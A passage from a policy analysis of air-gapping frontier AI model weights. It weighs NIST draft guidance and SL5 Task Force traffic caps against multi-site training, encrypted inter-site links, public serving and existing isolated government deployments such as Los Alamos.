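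The nearest figure for lead time comes from a much smaller project. McKay reports in *Microsoft Deploys Secure, Air-Gapped GPT-4 AI Model for US Intelligence Agencies* that Microsoft spent 18 months on the isolated service, including overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. A developer rebuilding a site already full of customers' work could easily need longer.

### What NIST means by an air gap

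NIST's draft gives limited support for isolating weights, because it mentions air gaps as a way to protect training data. Guo and Tomlinson list several protections that data centres must have, including encryption, identity checks and "sometimes physical air-gapping". The stated purpose is to keep that data untainted and compliant with rules such as medical privacy law, European and Californian data protection law, and requirements for sensitive government information. A hospital's records might therefore need an isolated system even if no foreign state wanted the model.

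The draft relies more on zero trust and secure hardware to prevent theft of the model itself. Guo and Tomlinson write that zero trust prevents an attacker from stealing the model even if one component fails, but Storm-0558's use of forged login tokens showed that this claim is too strong. Guo and Tomlinson also suggest that some high-security sites could limit how fast data enters and leaves, which is closer to the SL5 Task Force's approach.

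The draft can't settle whether SCIF rules fit a large site, because NIST has left buildings, power, cooling and staff to a separate project. The draft may still matter commercially. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by lawyers at Wiley Rein, points out that the guidance is voluntary but earlier NIST publications became conditions of federal contracts. The public comment period closed on 25 September.

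### One model, several sites

The Foundation for American Innovation found, in a comparison of security standards, that the chips in a training cluster exchange so much data that it is hard to inspect with ordinary tools. This makes it difficult to divide a cluster into small compartments and check everything that passes between them. A single strong boundary around the whole cluster looks more practical, which favours isolation, but drawing that boundary is harder when the cluster stretches across several states.

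Developers link sites because one place may not have enough land and electricity. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud business, says training the newest models now takes multiple data centres. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta and plans to add others. The network has 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre. Microsoft says linking sites can cut the time a job takes from several months to weeks.

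Training requires fast links between the sites. In each round, every chip processes a slice of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The chips then combine their results, and every copy of the model makes the same update before the next round, so one slow link leaves hundreds of thousands of chips idle.

This conflicts with the SL5 draft, which keeps each weight enclave in one facility and lets enclaves exchange large files only on encrypted drives. A complete set of changes to a 2 TB model could also be about 2 TB. Under RAND's suggested cap of 5 per cent of the model's size a year, a single exchange would use up 20 years' allowance. Compression would help, but a cap high enough to allow thousands of these exchanges would be far too high to stop a thief from taking the weights.

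Drives can carry the data, but not quickly enough. A courier who takes six hours to deliver 2 TB matches a steady connection of about 740 megabits a second, but the chips would wait six hours for each delivery. A training run that needed 50,000 exchanges, a hypothetical but modest number, would take about 137 years at one exchange a day.

The task force lists this problem among the draft's main open questions. It says that training across sites may be infeasible under the rule, or may need very different methods. Its only example, which it calls speculative, is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Each site could train its own copy for a day, then exchange the changes with other sites on drives. The copies would diverge between exchanges, and it isn't clear how much this would harm the result.

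A simpler option is to put different stages of training in different enclaves. One site could do the pretraining, and a courier could then carry the weights to another for reinforcement learning. This takes a handful of trips instead of thousands, though each trip takes a complete model outside the secure sites.

The developer could also build one very large site. If a whole campus counts as a single facility, an enclave could contain hundreds of thousands of chips, and the rule would affect only the few developers that need more. But those developers have the most valuable weights. If a rival trained across three similar sites, a company limited to one would have a third as much computing power for its largest run.

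### Encrypted cables between sites

One alternative is to connect the enclaves over encrypted links. The task force already permits such links between other parts of the SL5 network and says that evidence could change its requirements. Guo and Tomlinson warn that linking data centres exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept traffic or insert themselves between the two ends. Microsoft's dedicated cables carry no one else's data, but a cable between Wisconsin and Georgia is too long to guard along its whole length.

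The draft requires encryption devices from two manufacturers, which protects against a mistake by one of them. But both devices may use the same standard cipher, and a weakness in that cipher would defeat both. A site takes years to build and may run for decades, so its designers shouldn't assume that today's encryption will stay secure that long.

A state could also record encrypted traffic now and hope to decrypt it later. This matters less for weights than for diplomatic messages, because a leading model from 2026 will probably be of little interest in 2031. A state that could break the encryption during training would be a more serious threat. If it had a starting copy of the weights, it could follow all changes to the model as fast as the cable carried them, without entering a building or setting off an alarm.

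Government help might reduce this risk. The NSA certifies stronger encryption devices for government agencies and their contractors, and the task force suggests that AI companies may prefer these devices if they can get them. The draft leaves open whether commercial encryption devices are good enough against a state. Until that is settled, forbidding links between enclaves is the cautious choice for the few models that most need protection, but it would be expensive to do for everything else.

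### Serving the public

A public service can't be fully isolated, because customers' questions have to get in and answers have to get out. Guo and Tomlinson describe an "AI gateway" that receives outside requests, filters them, sends them to the right servers and keeps a record. Many services also need more than a channel for short messages, because they look up a customer's documents or a live database before answering, and AI agents exchange data with other companies' systems as they work. The busiest services have too much traffic to operate under a traffic cap low enough to stop bulk theft.

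A company can instead isolate its models only until it releases them. The SL5 Task Force designed its network for this. At release, a copy goes to connected servers and that model loses the protection. If release comes three months after training ends, isolation protects the model for those three months, which could matter a great deal if the model speeds up research. The benefit is smaller if the company builds its next model from the same pretrained weights, because a thief who steals the released version gets the most expensive part of its successor.

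The company could also keep its strongest model inside the isolated facility permanently and sell a smaller one. This gives the best protection of any arrangement that still earns money from the public, but a competitor that sells its strongest model may win the customers. The arrangement makes the most sense if, as the task force expects, the strongest models become more valuable for doing research than as products.

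A second possibility is to serve customers from separate sites. An intruder there could reach finished models but not unreleased ones, training checkpoints or research code. But the company could no longer move chips freely between training and serving customers, as Microsoft intends to do at Fairwater. If a serving site has 100,000 chips and customers use 70 per cent of them on average, then on average 30,000 chips sit idle, which a shared site could use for training.

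A company that moves servers from its public site into an isolated one could bring an attacker's code with them. Guo and Tomlinson explain that malicious code in firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a machine, can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. It would be safer to move machines only from the isolated site to the public one, after erasing them.

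Neither arrangement protects the released model's weights from someone who takes over the serving site. Only sealed hardware is meant to do that while customers stay connected, and it isn't ready. So for the next few years, a company that sells its best model to the public will have to rely on capped or monitored connections for that model, however it protects its other models.

### Models already running on isolated networks

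Governments have been running commercial models on isolated networks since at least 2024. In May of that year, Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft had set up a model based on GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a cloud with no internet connection. A Microsoft executive called it the first major language model to run entirely separate from the internet.

A year later, OpenAI delivered the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), in a passage quoted by van der Weij, describes an OpenAI representative arriving with armed guards and the weights in locked metal briefcases. The laboratory installed the model on its Venado supercomputer, which Keating says moved to a secure network only in August 2025, about three months after the weights arrived. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says only that the move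 took place earlier that year. Researchers there and at two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine.

So a leading model can be physically delivered and run on a classified network. The size of the machine limits what else this example shows. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. The same number of chips would fill 36 racks at Fairwater, and a site with 200,000 chips would have nearly 80 times as many. Venado is large enough to answer questions from scientists at three laboratories, but far too small to train a competitor to today's best models.

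Even isolated sites of this size are scarce. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), told congressional leaders in May that Los Alamos "remains the exception" and that the government had invested too little in similar computers. He noted that new models arrive every few months, while new computing capacity takes much longer. OpenAI would benefit if the government bought more computers to run OpenAI's models, but his point about timing is hard to dispute. It also applies to a private developer, which would have to order an isolated site before knowing what kind of model it will hold.

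Isolated deployment is now common enough that the Pentagon can plan to change suppliers. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reported in September that the department was preparing to finish moving its classified work from Anthropic's models to other companies' models. The plan suggests that the department can add new outside models to classified networks without years of rebuilding.

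Some agencies can also train models in isolation, on a modest scale. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, describes a product that lets US agencies adapt Nvidia's Nemotron models to their own data on air-gapped systems and keep the resulting weights. Nvidia has already trained these models, and anyone can download them. Adapting one takes far less computing than training a leading model from scratch, and needs no link between sites.

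These cases are also poor evidence about whether isolation works with paying customers. The analysts and weapons scientists who use the models already work on the classified network, so their questions never have to cross its boundary. A bank or a student would have to connect from outside the network.

The government deployments, including the one at Los Alamos, also don't show that isolation kept anyone from stealing the weights. The agencies isolated these systems mainly to protect their own secrets. OpenAI was selling GPT-4 and o3 over the internet at the same time, so a thief could have targeted copies elsewhere. A better test would be for a developer to train an unreleased model from start to finish at one isolated site, beginning with a model small enough that a failed attempt would not delay the developer by a year.
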